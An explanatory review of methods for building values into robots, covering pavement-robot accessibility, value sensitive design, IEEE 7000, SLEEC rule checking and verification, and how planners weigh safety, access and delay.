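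Too many robots on a pavement can be a problem even if each one behaves courteously. When Han and colleagues showed people a picture of several robots on a pavement, 14 of the 15 reacted badly. Two hesitated because they found it hard to judge whether there was enough space between the robots and couldn't predict how the robots would move. Pelikan and colleagues argue that street robots get through only because people effectively let them pass, and each extra robot depends on more of that goodwill. Changing the software in individual robots can't solve this. One roboticist in Han and colleagues' study suggested limiting how many robots may use a road at once. Another imagined a robot lane that lights up only when a robot is coming. Pedestrians would have the whole pavement the rest of the time, but the lane would be little use to anyone who can't see the lights.

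### What roboticists talk about

*Integrating Roboticist Values into a Value Sensitive Design Framework for Humanoid Robots* examines the values of people who build robots. Cheon and Su analysed 27 interviews with pioneers of humanoid robotics from an oral-history archive. The roboticists said very little about values or ethics. They mentioned safety by far the most, usually meaning that robots should not physically hurt users, and sometimes mentioned reliability, transparency and human dignity. Cheon and Su think the roboticists' engineering backgrounds may explain this. Seventeen of the 27 had come to robotics by chance or by gradually widening their research.

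The interviewers asked for life stories, though, and Cheon and Su acknowledge that these may gloss over people's personal philosophies. Someone who doesn't mention privacy when describing their career may still care about it.

Han and colleagues' interviews with eight younger practitioners, four of them from industry, are more informative because the researchers asked about access directly. All eight practitioners thought that disabled people should be involved early. The obstacles they described were mostly in how companies work. One engineer's company always put "high impact, low effort tasks first". If impact means the number of people affected, a company with this rule will keep postponing features that matter enormously to a few wheelchair users in favour of those that matter slightly to everybody. A product manager said that many start-ups would run out of money before finishing their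 first robot if they did the proper compliance work.

Bystanders care about safety, as roboticists do. Every disabled person Han and colleagues interviewed stressed it. But their idea of danger included having to leave the pavement for the road, and Bhat and Zhao's participants would add a broken cane. A safety analysis that considers only the force of a collision leaves out both of these dangers.

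### Should robots follow local norms?

A designer who has settled on some values still has to decide how the robot should behave on a particular street. One answer is to have it do what people there do. In *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020) write that an artificial agent with "norm competence" must obey its community's norms when it makes decisions. This makes sense because shared norms let people predict one another, which Reena couldn't do with a robot. Norms also differ between places, and a company that ignores the differences will impose its own local norms on everyone else.

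Li and colleagues asked American and Chinese respondents what a robot should do if a fire or a burst pipe threatened them in the bathroom. Americans preferred it to barge in (5.35, against 4.32 for knocking first), while Chinese respondents slightly preferred it to knock (4.79 against 4.56). Culture may not fully explain the difference, because the Americans were also about ten years older on average. Even so, a robot with one fixed rule would suit one group better than the other.

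Fiedler argues that robots should uphold values instead of copying norms, because a norm can be widely accepted and still be unjust. She rejects picking one set of norms for everyone, because this excludes people who don't share them. She also rejects having the robot adapt to whoever is in front of it, because it may stereotype them, for example by speaking German to elderly women but English to a person of colour. She suggests starting from values such as privacy, fairness and respect for human agency, or from what would help people lead fuller lives.

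Steinert and Coggins, philosophers at Delft, list seven problems with robots that comply with norms. One is the tyranny of the majority, and another is pluralistic ignorance, in which people follow a norm that most of them privately dislike because each assumes the others support it. They also warn that technology can change norms. This could plausibly happen with pavement robots. If people get used to stepping aside for them, a robot that copies local custom will learn that as the norm.

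Copying what most people do also gives too little weight to people who are rarely present. Han (2024), in *Integrating Urban Accessibility Into Human Robot Interaction Evaluation*, observes that tools for developing robot navigation, some of which use video of real pedestrians, often fail to represent people with mobility disabilities. If a pavement is hard to use in a wheelchair, few wheelchair users will appear in video recorded there, and a robot that learns from that video will be badly prepared to encounter them.

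Fiedler admits that her proposal remains largely conceptual and that there can be no final answer to what makes a norm just. Her proposal also conflicts with what some disabled people ask for. She says robots should not collect or analyse personal data to change how they treat individuals. But Thomas, who is blind, told Bhat and Zhao that he wanted autonomous vehicles to identify blind people, wheelchair users and people with guide dogs, because these people may misjudge where a robot is or what it will do. Both positions appeal to fairness, and a robot might satisfy both by recognising a cane or a wheelchair for the few seconds it needs to give way, without storing that information or trying to work out who the person is.

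Values give no guidance on everyday matters such as which side of the path to keep to, so a robot may as well follow local custom. Values are needed when the custom would put someone at a disadvantage. People seem to accept this approach in the hallway scenario, where they like the robot to keep right until someone needs it to move. Somebody must therefore decide which customs the robot may override.

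### Who should choose?

The company has a practical claim because it understands the machine, can change a whole fleet at once and is the obvious party to blame when something goes wrong. Four of the practitioners Han and colleagues interviewed also said that neglecting access can damage a company's reputation. But that pressure works only when complaints become public, as Ackerman's did; otherwise, the company collects the delivery fee while other people have to wait.

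Customers pay for the service, and in some cases they should have a large say in how the robot behaves. The owner of a household robot lives with the results of its settings, and so, to some extent, does the passenger in a driverless taxi. But someone who orders lunch to their office benefits when the delivery robot pushes through a crowd that they aren't in.

A city can weigh everyone's interests and enforce its decision. Devitt, Horne and colleagues (2021), in *Trust & Safety*, present the view of an Australian National University research project that democratic institutions should settle moral disagreements about robots, because these are no different from other moral disagreements. Disabled pedestrians are a minority and can be outvoted, which is why the project adds that democracies must respect fundamental rights. City officials are also not the same as the public. Half of the 40 participants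 in the Brussels workshops were civil servants, and the others came from industry and academia. A higher level of government may already have decided for the city, as Pennsylvania did by classifying robots as pedestrians.

The people a robot affects live with its drawbacks, and they know things that designers don't. In one of Han and colleagues' design workshops, a roboticist admitted to Adrianne, who uses a power wheelchair, that a robot would fetch her groceries more slowly than a human helper. "It's fine if it takes three times longer," she replied. She disliked inconveniencing people and wanted to manage by herself. A designer who optimised for speed would have overlooked these values.

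But a street has too many users to consult them all, and those who take part may disagree. In another workshop, a cane user wanted a robot that could change height so that she wouldn't have to bend, while her partner, a researcher, worried that it would frighten older people. Fiedler points out that even participatory design reflects the norms of whoever participates.

Customers have the weakest claim to decide how a robot behaves outdoors, and companies have a weak claim wherever they gain from other people's inconvenience. Elected bodies therefore have the best claim to set the minimum standards every robot must meet, provided they consult disabled people before the robots arrive and don't let a majority take away anyone's access to kerb ramps. Companies could reasonably decide the rest within the law, such as a robot's colour and whether it greets people.

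## How are values turned into rules a robot can follow?

A city might require robots to respect people's access to kerb ramps. Before an engineer can build to that requirement, somebody has to find out whom it should protect and from what, write it as rules a machine can follow, and make sure the rules don't contradict one another. Researchers have methods for each of these steps, but they have tried them mostly on software, care robots and cars.

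### Value sensitive design

Batya Friedman introduced value sensitive design in the 1990s as a way for designers to consider human values throughout their work. Designers who use it distinguish direct stakeholders, who use a system, from indirect stakeholders, who don't use it but are affected by it. For a delivery robot, the customer who orders lunch is a direct stakeholder, and every bystander is an indirect one. *About VSD* also mentions a tool for spotting people whom a design has excluded and a commitment to "progress (not perfection)".

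Designers carry out three kinds of investigation and repeat them as the design changes. Graubohm, Schräder and Maurer (2020), in *Value Sensitive Design in the Development of Driverless Vehicles*, show how this works for autoELF, a planned driverless family car that would carry children and elderly people and monitor passengers' health.

In a conceptual investigation, the designers list the stakeholders and consider which values are at stake. Monitoring passengers' health in a car, for example, serves their physical welfare but may invade their privacy. In an empirical investigation, the designers use interviews, surveys or observation to find out whether passengers worry about this and how much it matters to them. In a technical investigation, they examine how particular sensors and data-handling methods would affect each value. If passengers disagree about monitoring, the car could leave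 it off until a passenger agrees to it.

The method produces a list of stakeholders and their values, a record of where those values conflict, and eventually requirements. For example, designers concerned about privacy might decide not to store health data. Graubohm and colleagues translate this into a requirement that the system delete passengers' health data after the ride. A tester can check that, but the requirement doesn't fully protect privacy, because a car could meet it and still send the data to its control room during the ride.

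The autoELF team also matched the car's planned functions to the values each would help or harm. They noticed that preventing a child from changing the destination mostly serves the parents' values and reduces the child's freedom. No parents or children took part in this first round, because the engineers deliberately did it alone and planned to interview stakeholders later. Their list of stakeholders includes other road users, but their table of values doesn't, because they thought that functions unrelated to driving would hardly affect traffic. That seems right for a camera inside the car, but it is less obvious for help with loading a wheelchair, which could keep the car at the kerb for several minutes.

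### IEEE 7000

Value sensitive design leaves many decisions to the designer. Companies that want a fixed procedure can use IEEE 7000, a standard that the engineering association IEEE published in 2021 and the International Organization for Standardization adopted the following year. The approach built on the standard is called value-based engineering. *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000™* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2022) describes how it works. Both authors helped develop the standard, so their account of its benefits isn't independent.

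The project team first describes how the system would operate and whom it would affect. The team and representatives of those people then consider a question from each of three moral theories. The utilitarian question is which values the system would help or harm if people used it on a large scale. The virtue ethics question is how the system would affect people's characters in the long run. For duty ethics, team members identify which of their own principles the system affects and they would want society to keep. The team can add a fourth question if the local culture has a different ethical tradition.

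The team groups the answers into core values, such as privacy, and "value qualities", which are the forms a core value takes, such as informed consent. Stakeholders rarely think of everything, so the team adds missing qualities from law and philosophy. Executives and stakeholder representatives rank the groups. The team then turns each quality into an Ethical Value Requirement, works out what could stop the system from meeting it, and designs a "control" against each threat. It records the whole chain in a Value Register so anyone can later trace a feature back to the value it serves.

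An entry for the kerb ramp might start with access as the core value and a clear way off the road as the quality. The requirement could be that nobody has to wait in the road because of a robot. One threat is that robots stop on the ramp while waiting for the lights, and the control is to make them wait two metres back from the ramp. This is better than telling a robot to clear the ramp within four seconds, because a robot that waits elsewhere doesn't block the ramp in the first place. Some controls aren't technical. Spiekermann and Winkler give the example of a shop app with a button for summoning help, which is useless unless the shop employs enough staff to respond.

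In three case studies, each stakeholder named 16 to 19 values on average. For a Viennese telemedicine start-up, students found 54 ways the platform could violate values and 63 values it could promote. The chief technology officer of Yoma, a UNICEF platform, estimated that the method would change 80–85% of how one designs a system, and said he would use it again. But in one telemedicine case, the company had already decided what its product was for, and managers were less willing to change it. These results suggest that the method makes people think of many more values. They don't show that the finished products were better for anyone, and none of the products was a robot.

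### Does the result depend on who was invited?

A common objection to both methods is that the values designers find will depend on which participants they choose. Spiekermann and Winkler provide some evidence for this. Students in Vienna analysed a system for tracking the location of older customers inside a fashion shop. One group had read a list of values that included privacy, and named privacy as the most important ethical challenge. Another group, which hadn't read the list but had visited the shop and talked to older customers, decided that the most important value was helpfulness, meaning that customers could get assistance on the spot.

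Spiekermann and Winkler take this as a warning against ready-made lists. But the groups differed in both the list and the visit, so either could explain the result. The second group also talked to the people who stood to gain from the tracking, whereas someone who had only come in to get out of the rain might have put privacy first.

*Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work* (2026) raises a related problem with value sensitive design. In theory, everyone on Earth could be an indirect stakeholder in a technology, and the method leaves researchers to choose whom to include. The choice is especially hard with a pavement robot, which may pass thousands of people.

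Inviting the right people may not be enough either. *Design Patterns for the Common Good* (2025) discusses a criticism by the philosopher Manders-Huits, who argues that asking stakeholders what they value can't separate moral values from "mere preferences, wishes and whims". *Enabling Value Sensitive AI Systems through Participatory Design Fictions* (2019) cites Borning and Muller's criticism that the method is biased towards Western, liberal values.

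The objection is sound, but if designers consult nobody, their own values prevail by default. IEEE 7000 partly answers it by requiring the people who rank the values to take account of laws, human rights agreements and existing ethical guidelines. Spiekermann and Winkler expect this to move privacy back up the fashion shop's list. The requirement helps with values the law already protects, such as access to pavements in the United States, but does little for someone who is tired of stepping aside for robots. The ranking also reflects how important each value is to the organisation, which is a poor guide when bystanders bear the burdens.

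Fieldwork can correct some of this. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings* (2025), a study of care-home robots that drew on several stakeholder groups, recommends doing research where the robot will work instead of relying on existing lists, and calls its own list "not exhaustive". A company could also record who was missing when it wrote each requirement. With that record, a later complaint from a cane user counts as new evidence, and nobody can dismiss it by saying that the company has already consulted the public.

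### From capabilities to rules

Neither method produces anything a planner can execute. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-stage process that does. The process uses SLEEC rules, which are social, legal, ethical, empathetic or cultural rules of the form "when this happens, do that, unless...". The paper's example is ALMI, a prototype care robot that helps someone with mild cognitive and physical impairments to cook pasta, and calls for help in an emergency. ALMI works in a home, but designers of a public robot would go through the same stages.

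In the first stage, the developers list the robot's capabilities. Some capabilities create a need for rules, because a camera that can spot a fall can also film visitors. A rule can also require a new capability, since a robot that can tell when someone is unwell ought to have a way of getting help. The list contains events, which happen at a particular moment (a smoke alarm sounds, the robot makes a call), and measures, which the robot can look up at any time (whether the user is busy, for example).

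In the second stage, a group turns general principles into rules. The group might include ethicists, lawyers, developers, regulators and users. They use proxies, which are practical stand-ins for a principle. For ALMI, the proxy for respecting autonomy is the person's assent, which the robot detects through speech recognition. The proxy is narrower than the principle, because someone might say yes only to stop the robot asking.

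Three of the resulting rules, put into ordinary English, are:

- **R1:** *When* it is time for a meal, *then* tell the user *within* 10 minutes, *unless* the user is busy, *then* remind them later.
- **R2:** *When* the smoke alarm sounds, *then* call emergency support *within* 2 minutes.
- **R3:** *When* someone is on the floor, *then* call emergency support *within* 4 minutes, *unless* the person does not assent, *then* make no such call *within* 4 minutes.

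"When" introduces the event that triggers the rule, and "then" introduces the response. "Within" sets a deadline for the response or, if the response is a prohibition, as at the end of R3, how long it lasts. Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements*, explain that every prohibition needs such a limit, because a prohibition without one would disable the action permanently. Their version of the language also has "otherwise", which introduces what the robot must do if it misses a deadline. Under one of their rules, if a firefighting drone's camera starts recording near a person, the drone must sound an alarm within two seconds, and if it misses that deadline, it must fly home.

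"Unless" introduces an exception, and exceptions can have exceptions of their own. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, analyse a rule for a care-home robot that a user has asked to open the curtains. The robot should open them, unless the user is undressed, in which case it refuses and explains why, unless the user is highly distressed, in which case it opens them after all. In logical terms this amounts to three separate instructions:

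- asked ∧ dressed → open
- asked ∧ ¬dressed ∧ ¬distressed → keep closed ∧ explain
- asked ∧ ¬dressed ∧ distressed → open

(The symbol ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and the arrow means "if the left side is true, do the right side".)

Troquard and colleagues point out that "unless" implies less than people tend to assume. "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" doesn't rule out her joining remotely from Rome. Likewise, "give way unless there is someone behind you" doesn't tell a robot what to do when there is someone behind it. Rule writers therefore also need to state what should happen in the exception.

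### The smoke alarm and the fall

The third stage of the process is to check the rules against one another. This check reveals a conflict between R2 and R3, although each looks reasonable on its own.

Suppose someone falls and doesn't assent to a call. R3 now bans the call for four minutes. If the smoke alarm sounds one minute after the fall, R2 requires a call by minute three, but the ban lasts until minute four, so the robot has to break one of the rules. The same happens whenever the alarm sounds within two minutes of the fall, because the deadline for the call passes before the ban ends. If the alarm sounds later, the robot can wait for the ban to end and still call in time.

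Calinescu and colleagues suggest cutting the ban to one minute. Since R2 always allows two minutes from the alarm, this leaves the robot at least one minute in which to call:

| Alarm sounds (minutes after the fall) | Call due by | Time left to call with a 4-minute ban | Time left to call with a 1-minute ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minute 2 | None | 1 minute |
| 1 | Minute 3 | None | 2 minutes |
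| 2 | Minute 4 | None | 2 minutes |
| 3 | Minute 5 | 1 minute | 2 minutes |

(Calinescu and colleagues give the original ban as 3 minutes in their prose but 4 minutes in their table of rules. The figures here follow their table.)

The drawback of the shorter ban is that the robot now has to respect a fallen person's firm refusal of help for only one minute. After that, the rules neither require nor forbid a call. The designers could instead have kept the four-minute ban and lifted it whenever the smoke alarm sounded. That would also remove the conflict, and it would give more weight to the person's wishes when there is no fire. Both repairs are consistent, so the checker can't be used to choose between them.

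Even with the shorter ban, a robot that delays its call can be forced to break a rule. Suppose the alarm sounds and the robot still hasn't called a minute and a half later, when the person falls and refuses help. The new ban ends two and a half minutes after the alarm, half a minute past R2's deadline. A robot that calls as soon as it hears the alarm avoids this, but R2 doesn't require it to call that soon.

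R3 also fails unconscious people, who most need an ambulance. They can't assent, so R3 treats them as if they had refused. It forbids the robot from calling an ambulance for four minutes and never requires it to call one afterwards. Calinescu and colleagues classify this as over-restrictiveness, meaning that the rules stop the robot from doing something it is meant to do.

They solve this by adding a measure called "userResponsive" and applying the ban only if the person is responsive and doesn't assent. The revised rule, R3′, is roughly: when someone is on the floor, call within 4 minutes, unless they are responsive and do not assent, in which case make no call for 1 minute. The robot now needs a way to tell whether a person is responsive, so the designers have to go back to the first stage. The robot might ask "Are you okay?" and use a trained model to detect whether the person responds.

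### How many faults does checking find?

Comparing rules in pairs is enough to find the conflict between R2 and R3. Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, check a whole set at once. Their software translates the rules into logic. To look for conflicts, it searches for a situation in which an event triggers a rule but the other rules already block the response. To look for gaps, it needs a list of "concerns", which are outcomes the rules ought to prevent, and it searches for a sequence of events in which one of them occurs even though the system has obeyed every rule.

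Feng and colleagues tried this on 233 rules for nine systems, including care robots, a forest-protection drone and software to help driverless cars make way for emergency vehicles. They found 20 conflicts that arise only in particular situations, eight redundant rules and two cases where the rules were too restrictive. They also found 38 gaps, with at least one in every system. The emergency-vehicle software had four conflicts and nine gaps, even though it had only 19 rules.

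The people who wrote the rules had already met to review them carefully by hand. They had understandably missed all these faults, since each conflict depended on an unusual combination of conditions. The software took less than a minute per system on a laptop. The rule writers corrected the faults mostly by adding rules.

These counts are good evidence that people overlook conflicts and gaps, but the evidence that the software helps people fix them is weaker. The study had no comparison group without the tool, and the rule writers were also co-authors, though Feng and colleagues kept them separate from those who built the tool. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) reports a test of a later version on four case studies, with only four stakeholders. Lawyers and ethicists also struggle to read the output of some checkers, so *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs*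 (2025) presents software that uses a language model to explain the conflicts to them.

### Building the robot and verifying it

In the fourth stage, engineers connect the terms in the rules to the robot's sensors and software. They can train the robot on examples that show which behaviour follows the rules and which breaks them. They can also add guardrails, separate checks that block forbidden actions while the robot is working.

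This step can reintroduce mistakes. Calinescu and colleagues describe the guardrail for R3′ as blocking the emergency call unless the person assents or something more urgent, such as a smoke alarm, takes priority. This description is presumably shorthand, but it omits the condition "userResponsive", so a robot programmed from it would again leave an unconscious person without help.

The fifth stage, verification, is meant to catch errors in the robot's design before it is deployed. Engineers model the control software in RoboChart, a diagram language. A tool translates the model and the rules into the same mathematical notation, then searches for a sequence of events that the model allows but the rules forbid. It prints any such sequence it finds as a trace, in which each "tock" marks one unit of time.

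In the ALMI example, the engineers have accidentally made the robot prioritize finishing its current task. The trace begins at mealtime. The user isn't busy, so the robot tells them it is time to eat and sets off to fetch the ingredients. Then the user falls. The robot takes three tocks, each a minute long, to stop fetching the ingredients, and two more to get the user's assent and call for help. The call comes five minutes after the fall, but the rule allows only four.

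The fault appears only if the person falls while the robot is busy, so a tester who staged a fall while the robot was idle would have seen it respond promptly. An automatic search can find such combinations without anyone having to think of them. Once a model passes, other tools can generate the robot's code from it, which reduces the chance that a programmer will introduce a new error.

### A rule for the kerb ramp

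As an illustration, the four-second requirement for kerb ramps might become this SLEEC rule:

> *When* a person comes within five metres of a ramp and the robot is on it, *then* clear the ramp *within* 4 seconds, *unless* the way off is blocked, *then* call a remote operator *within* 1 second.

A roboticist in Han and colleagues' study similarly suggested that robots should automatically replan when they detect people approaching a kerb cut. The rule above applies to anyone who approaches, so the robot doesn't need to work out who is disabled. The robot therefore moves out of the way more often than necessary, but this avoids the dispute over whether robots should identify disabled people at all.

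The designers still have to define "clear the ramp" in a way that keeps the robot off the textured paving beside it.

The rule also has a gap, because it applies only if the robot is already on the ramp when the person crosses the five-metre line. A robot that drives onto the ramp a second later doesn't trigger the rule and can stay there indefinitely. Software like Feng and colleagues' could find this gap only if somebody had listed "a robot enters a ramp that someone is about to use" as a concern, and anyone who thought of that would probably have written a better rule already.

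### What checking cannot establish

No check can show that a set of rules is complete. The software finds gaps only in how the rules cover the concerns people give it, and Calinescu and colleagues accept that it is hard to tell when a set is sufficient. They cite Alan Turing's remark that nobody can write rules for every conceivable circumstance. This complicates verification, because *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024) treats complete requirements as a precondition for it. The same work notes that engineers are used to writing requirements for fairly narrow settings, whereas an autonomous system has to deal with bystanders and regulators as well as users. Verifying a pavement robot shows only that a model of the robot obeys the rules its designers thought of.

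Rules also depend on what the robot perceives. In the SLEEC language, a measure always has a value immediately available. A sensor can supply the air temperature, but Getir Yaman and colleagues note that a robot may have to infer a person's distress from their heart rate, facial expression and tone of voice, and it may get this wrong. Several people in Han and colleagues' study doubted that robots would recognise the many kinds of mobility aid and the different ways people use them. If a robot on a ramp fails to detect an approaching wheelchair, its software never registers the event that triggers the rule, and its records will show that it obeyed the rule.

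Even an accurate sensor can mislead a robot if what it measures is a poor proxy for what the robot needs to know. One of Getir Yaman and colleagues' example rules lifts the drone's restrictions on filming near people when the air is hotter than 35°C, because such heat is supposed to indicate a fire. But a July afternoon in Seville can be that hot without one. ALMI could make a similar mistake with someone who can groan but not speak after a stroke. It may classify them as responsive and not assenting, and so delay the call.

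Finally, checking rules logically doesn't settle disagreements about values. Feng and colleagues' rule writers had to discuss at length whether it was bad for patients to be able to disconnect the sensors that monitor their health. Some people will see that as a danger and others as a right. Calinescu and colleagues want better methods for stakeholders to negotiate such questions, including criteria for deciding when to stop. Until those exist, a rule may express a compromise as a number, such as the one minute for which ALMI must respect a refusal, and few people will notice the compromise.

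There may be no acceptable compromise. The stakeholders might not agree on the rules, the robot might need a capability that is impossible or too expensive, or removing the capabilities that caused problems might make it useless. Calinescu and colleagues say that the developers should then cancel the robot, and they call this "a positive outcome" because it keeps a machine that could violate people's norms out of use.

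A company that has already spent its investors' money may find it hard to cancel a robot. Cancelling is easier at the first stage, when the robot is still a list of capabilities, than after the company has built a fleet. But the practitioners Han and colleagues interviewed said that robotics companies often deal with accessibility only after something has gone wrong, and by then the robots are already on the pavement.

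## How does a planning algorithm trade one value against another?

Several plans can satisfy a robot's rules and still affect people differently. One may be slightly safer while another makes someone wait less, and the planner has to choose between them in a fraction of a second.

Engineers mostly build this choice in one of three ways. A weighted sum converts every effect of a plan into a common unit and adds the effects up, so a large gain on one value can make up for a loss on another. A hard constraint rejects any plan that crosses a limit. Strict priority ranks the values and compares plans on the top one first, moving to the next only when the plans are exactly level. (Mathematicians call this a lexicographic order, because dictionaries sort words the same way, letter by letter.)

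### The kerb ramp in numbers

The three methods can produce different decisions even for a robot on a kerb ramp. The figures below are invented and assume a quiet street, where it is slightly safer for everyone, including the wheelchair user waiting in the road, if the robot stays put.

| | Stay on the ramp | Back off |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a collision | 1 in a million | 3 in a million |
| Delay to the delivery | None | 25 seconds |
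| Time the robot blocks the wheelchair user | 30 seconds | 3 seconds |

Suppose the designers use a weighted sum. They charge 10 million units for a collision, 1 unit for each second of delay, and *w* units for each second of blocking. Multiplying the collision charge by its probability gives 10 units for staying and 30 for backing off, so the totals are:

- Stay: 10 + 0 + 30*w* = 10 + 30*w*
- Back off: 30 + 25 + 3*w* = 55 + 3*w*

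These are equal when 27*w* = 45, or *w* = 5/3. The robot therefore backs off if its designers value a second of the wheelchair user's time at more than about 1.7 seconds of delivery delay.

The robot's choice depends on the collision charge as well as the access weight. At *w* = 2, staying has a cost of 70 and backing off has a cost of 61, so the robot backs off. If a safety team then doubles the collision charge to 20 million, the costs rise to 80 and 91, and the robot stays. The wheelchair user now waits ten times as long, even though the access weight hasn't changed.

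If safety has strict priority, the robot stays, because the risk is one in a million if it stays and three in a million if it backs off. It would stay even if the person had to wait half an hour and backing off added a risk of only one in a billion.

A third team might set a limit of 5 in a million on collision risk and rank access next. Both plans meet that limit, so the robot backs off. That seems sensible, but the same design would behave oddly in other cases. The delivery's delay counts only when two plans block the person for exactly the same time, so the robot would accept an hour's delay to spare someone one second. It would also reject backing off at a risk of 5.1 in a million and accept it at 4.9, although no engineer can estimate the risk of a single manoeuvre that precisely.

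### When every plan breaks a rule

Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, compare weighing costs to consequentialism, which judges an act by its results, and constraints to duties, which hold whatever the results. They think a car needs both costs and constraints. Expressing "never hit a pedestrian" as a cost a million times larger than the cost of jerky steering can make the calculation unstable and produce abrupt or extreme commands.

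Constraints are a problem when no plan satisfies them all. In one of Gerdes and Thornton's simulations, an obstacle blocks a car's lane. If the car may never cross a lane boundary, it stops, and the drivers behind it have a larger obstacle to get around. The usual remedy is a soft constraint, which the planner obeys whenever it can and otherwise breaks at a very high penalty. The car can then use the other lane if nothing is coming, or the shoulder.

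Designers can also rank the constraints by varying those costs. Gerdes and Thornton put avoiding pedestrians and cyclists first, then other vehicles, then everything else. They would treat traffic laws as ordinary costs, since human drivers already bend them, for example by crossing a double yellow line to pass a double-parked car.

Soft constraints work well when a van blocks a lane. They work less well for the law on stopped school buses, which a planner could break whenever nobody seemed about to cross, if the penalty were low enough. They also bring weights back into the design, since somebody has to set the penalty for each violation.

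### Ranking only what people have agreed on

A company may know that safety comes before comfort but not whether it is worse for a car to leave its lane or to pass too close to a parked van. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky et al., 2019) describes a way to write down the priority of safety over comfort while leaving the lane question undecided. The method was developed for the self-driving cars of nuTonomy, a company owned by the car-parts maker Aptiv.

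Each rule in a rulebook is a formula that scores how badly an outcome violates it, with zero meaning full compliance. A speed-limit rule could score 1 for any breach, but then a car that had to speed briefly would get the same score whether or not it slowed down again. Censi and colleagues prefer to score the time spent above the limit, or that time multiplied by the excess speed. For collisions with people, they suggest scoring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that slowing down still improves the score when a crash is unavoidable.

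The designers then rank the rules, but they don't have to rank every pair. One plan counts as at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some higher-ranked rule. If neither plan is at least as good as the other, the two are incomparable.

Censi and colleagues illustrate this with four paths for a car that meets an obstacle in its lane:

| Path | Blocked? | Leaves its lane? | Too close to the obstacle? | Length |
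|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: stop behind it | Yes | No | Yes | Shortest |
| B: squeeze past | No | No | Yes | Second shortest |
| C: cross the line | No | Yes | No | Second longest |
| D: cross the line and go wider | No | Yes | No | Longest |

Suppose that not getting blocked ranks highest, path length ranks lowest, and the designers have left lane keeping and clearance unranked against each other in the middle. Path A is then the worst of the four, and C beats D because it is shorter. B and C are incomparable, because they do equally well on not getting blocked, but B is better on lane keeping and C is better on clearance. Two plans tie only if they score the same on every rule, and then it doesn't matter which one the car takes. The choice between B and C does matter, but the rulebook doesn't determine which one the car should take.

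The car still has to act, so developers add priorities until the order is complete. If lane keeping ranks above clearance, the planner selects B, and if clearance ranks higher, it selects C. Censi and colleagues ran both versions on a Renault Zoe's planner, and the planned path changed accordingly. Developers can also give two rules the same rank and combine them using weights. In a lane change near a junction, changing one weight moved the car's path.

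Censi and colleagues see the gaps as useful freedom for manufacturers. They also argue that national or global regulation, not engineers, should set the important priorities after public debate, especially those about safety and liability. But a gap can leave an important choice to the wrong party. A city rulebook for pavement robots might put safety first and leave access and punctuality unranked. If both plans on the ramp are safe enough, they are then incomparable, and the delivery company decides whether the wheelchair user or the customer waits.

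nuTonomy's rulebook had about 15 rules for a limited area. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore, including not scaring farm animals, would take about 200 rules in a dozen priority groups. They put human safety first and considered the order of the other groups open to discussion.

### Can a trivial difference decide?

A ranking can have consequences its designers might not expect. In another of the Zoe tests, the car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second when two imaginary vehicles appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane. The test limited braking to 3.5 metres per second squared, so the car needed about 13 metres to stop and could not avoid a crash. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, because that path gave it more room to brake and a slower impact. When the rulebook gave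 higher priority to avoiding collisions that were the car's own fault, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle coming the wrong way, even though the impact was faster.

Some people will think this choice is right because the other driver was in the wrong lane. But under strict priority, the planner would make the same choice no matter how much faster the second crash was. Likewise, on the ramp, a billionth of extra risk outweighs a wait of any length. If the top rule gives a continuous score, two plans will almost never tie on it, so the rules below it will rarely matter.

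One possible repair is to penalize a plan only when it crosses a limit, as Censi and colleagues do for clearance. Their rule scores max(0, *C* − *d*), where *d* is the distance to the obstacle and *C* is the clearance the designers want. Any distance greater than *C* scores zero, so a car gets no credit for leaving more room. A safety rule for the ramp could likewise score only the risk above 5 in a million. Both plans would then score zero on safety, and the planner would choose between them based on access. If every available plan exceeded the limit, the planner would choose the one that exceeded it least, whereas a hard constraint would rule out every plan.

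This answers most of the objection, but a tiny difference can still decide the matter close to the limit. The designers also need a similar threshold for access. Without one, a one-second difference in blocking will outweigh an hour's delay.

### What does it cost to follow a moral principle?

Instead of ranking single outcomes, designers can test the robot's whole policy. Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, published in 2021, keep the robot's task separate from its ethics. The task is a Markov decision process, which is a model that lists the possible situations, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads to each new situation, and a reward for getting there. The value of a policy π in a situation *s*, written V^π(*s*), is the total reward it can expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less. The ethics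 is a moral principle ρ, a test that a policy either passes or fails. The planner then solves:

> maximise V^π, subject to ρ(π)

Svegliato and colleagues argue against adding ethics to the reward because a small change to the reward can change behaviour greatly and unpredictably, and because a single score forces designers to convert moral considerations into the same units as journey time.

They call the value lost by following the principle the price of morality. If π\* is the best policy without the principle and π\*ρ is the best one with it, the price is the largest gap between them in any situation:

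> ψ = max over *s* of | V^π\*ρ(*s*) − V^π\*(*s*) |

They worked out three such principles, each a deliberately simple version of an ethical theory. Divine command theory becomes a list of forbidden situations that the policy must have no chance of entering. The theory of prima facie duties, which holds that duties can conflict and override one another, becomes a list of penalties for neglected duties, and the expected total penalty must stay within a set limit. Virtue ethics becomes a set of examples, and the policy may take an action only if a moral exemplar took it in the same situation.

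The simulated car had to drive across a small city as fast as it could. It could go 10 miles an hour below the speed limit, at the limit or 10 above it, on roads where pedestrian traffic was heavy a fifth of the time. Since the reward was based on time, the price is roughly the extra journey time:

| Principle | What it required | Price on three trips |
|---|---|---|
| Divine command theory | Never exceed the limit | 15%, 15%, 20% |
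| Divine command theory | Also drive below the limit among heavy pedestrian traffic | 21%, 22%, 28% |
| Prima facie duties | Keep expected penalties within 3 | 16%, 17%, 24% |
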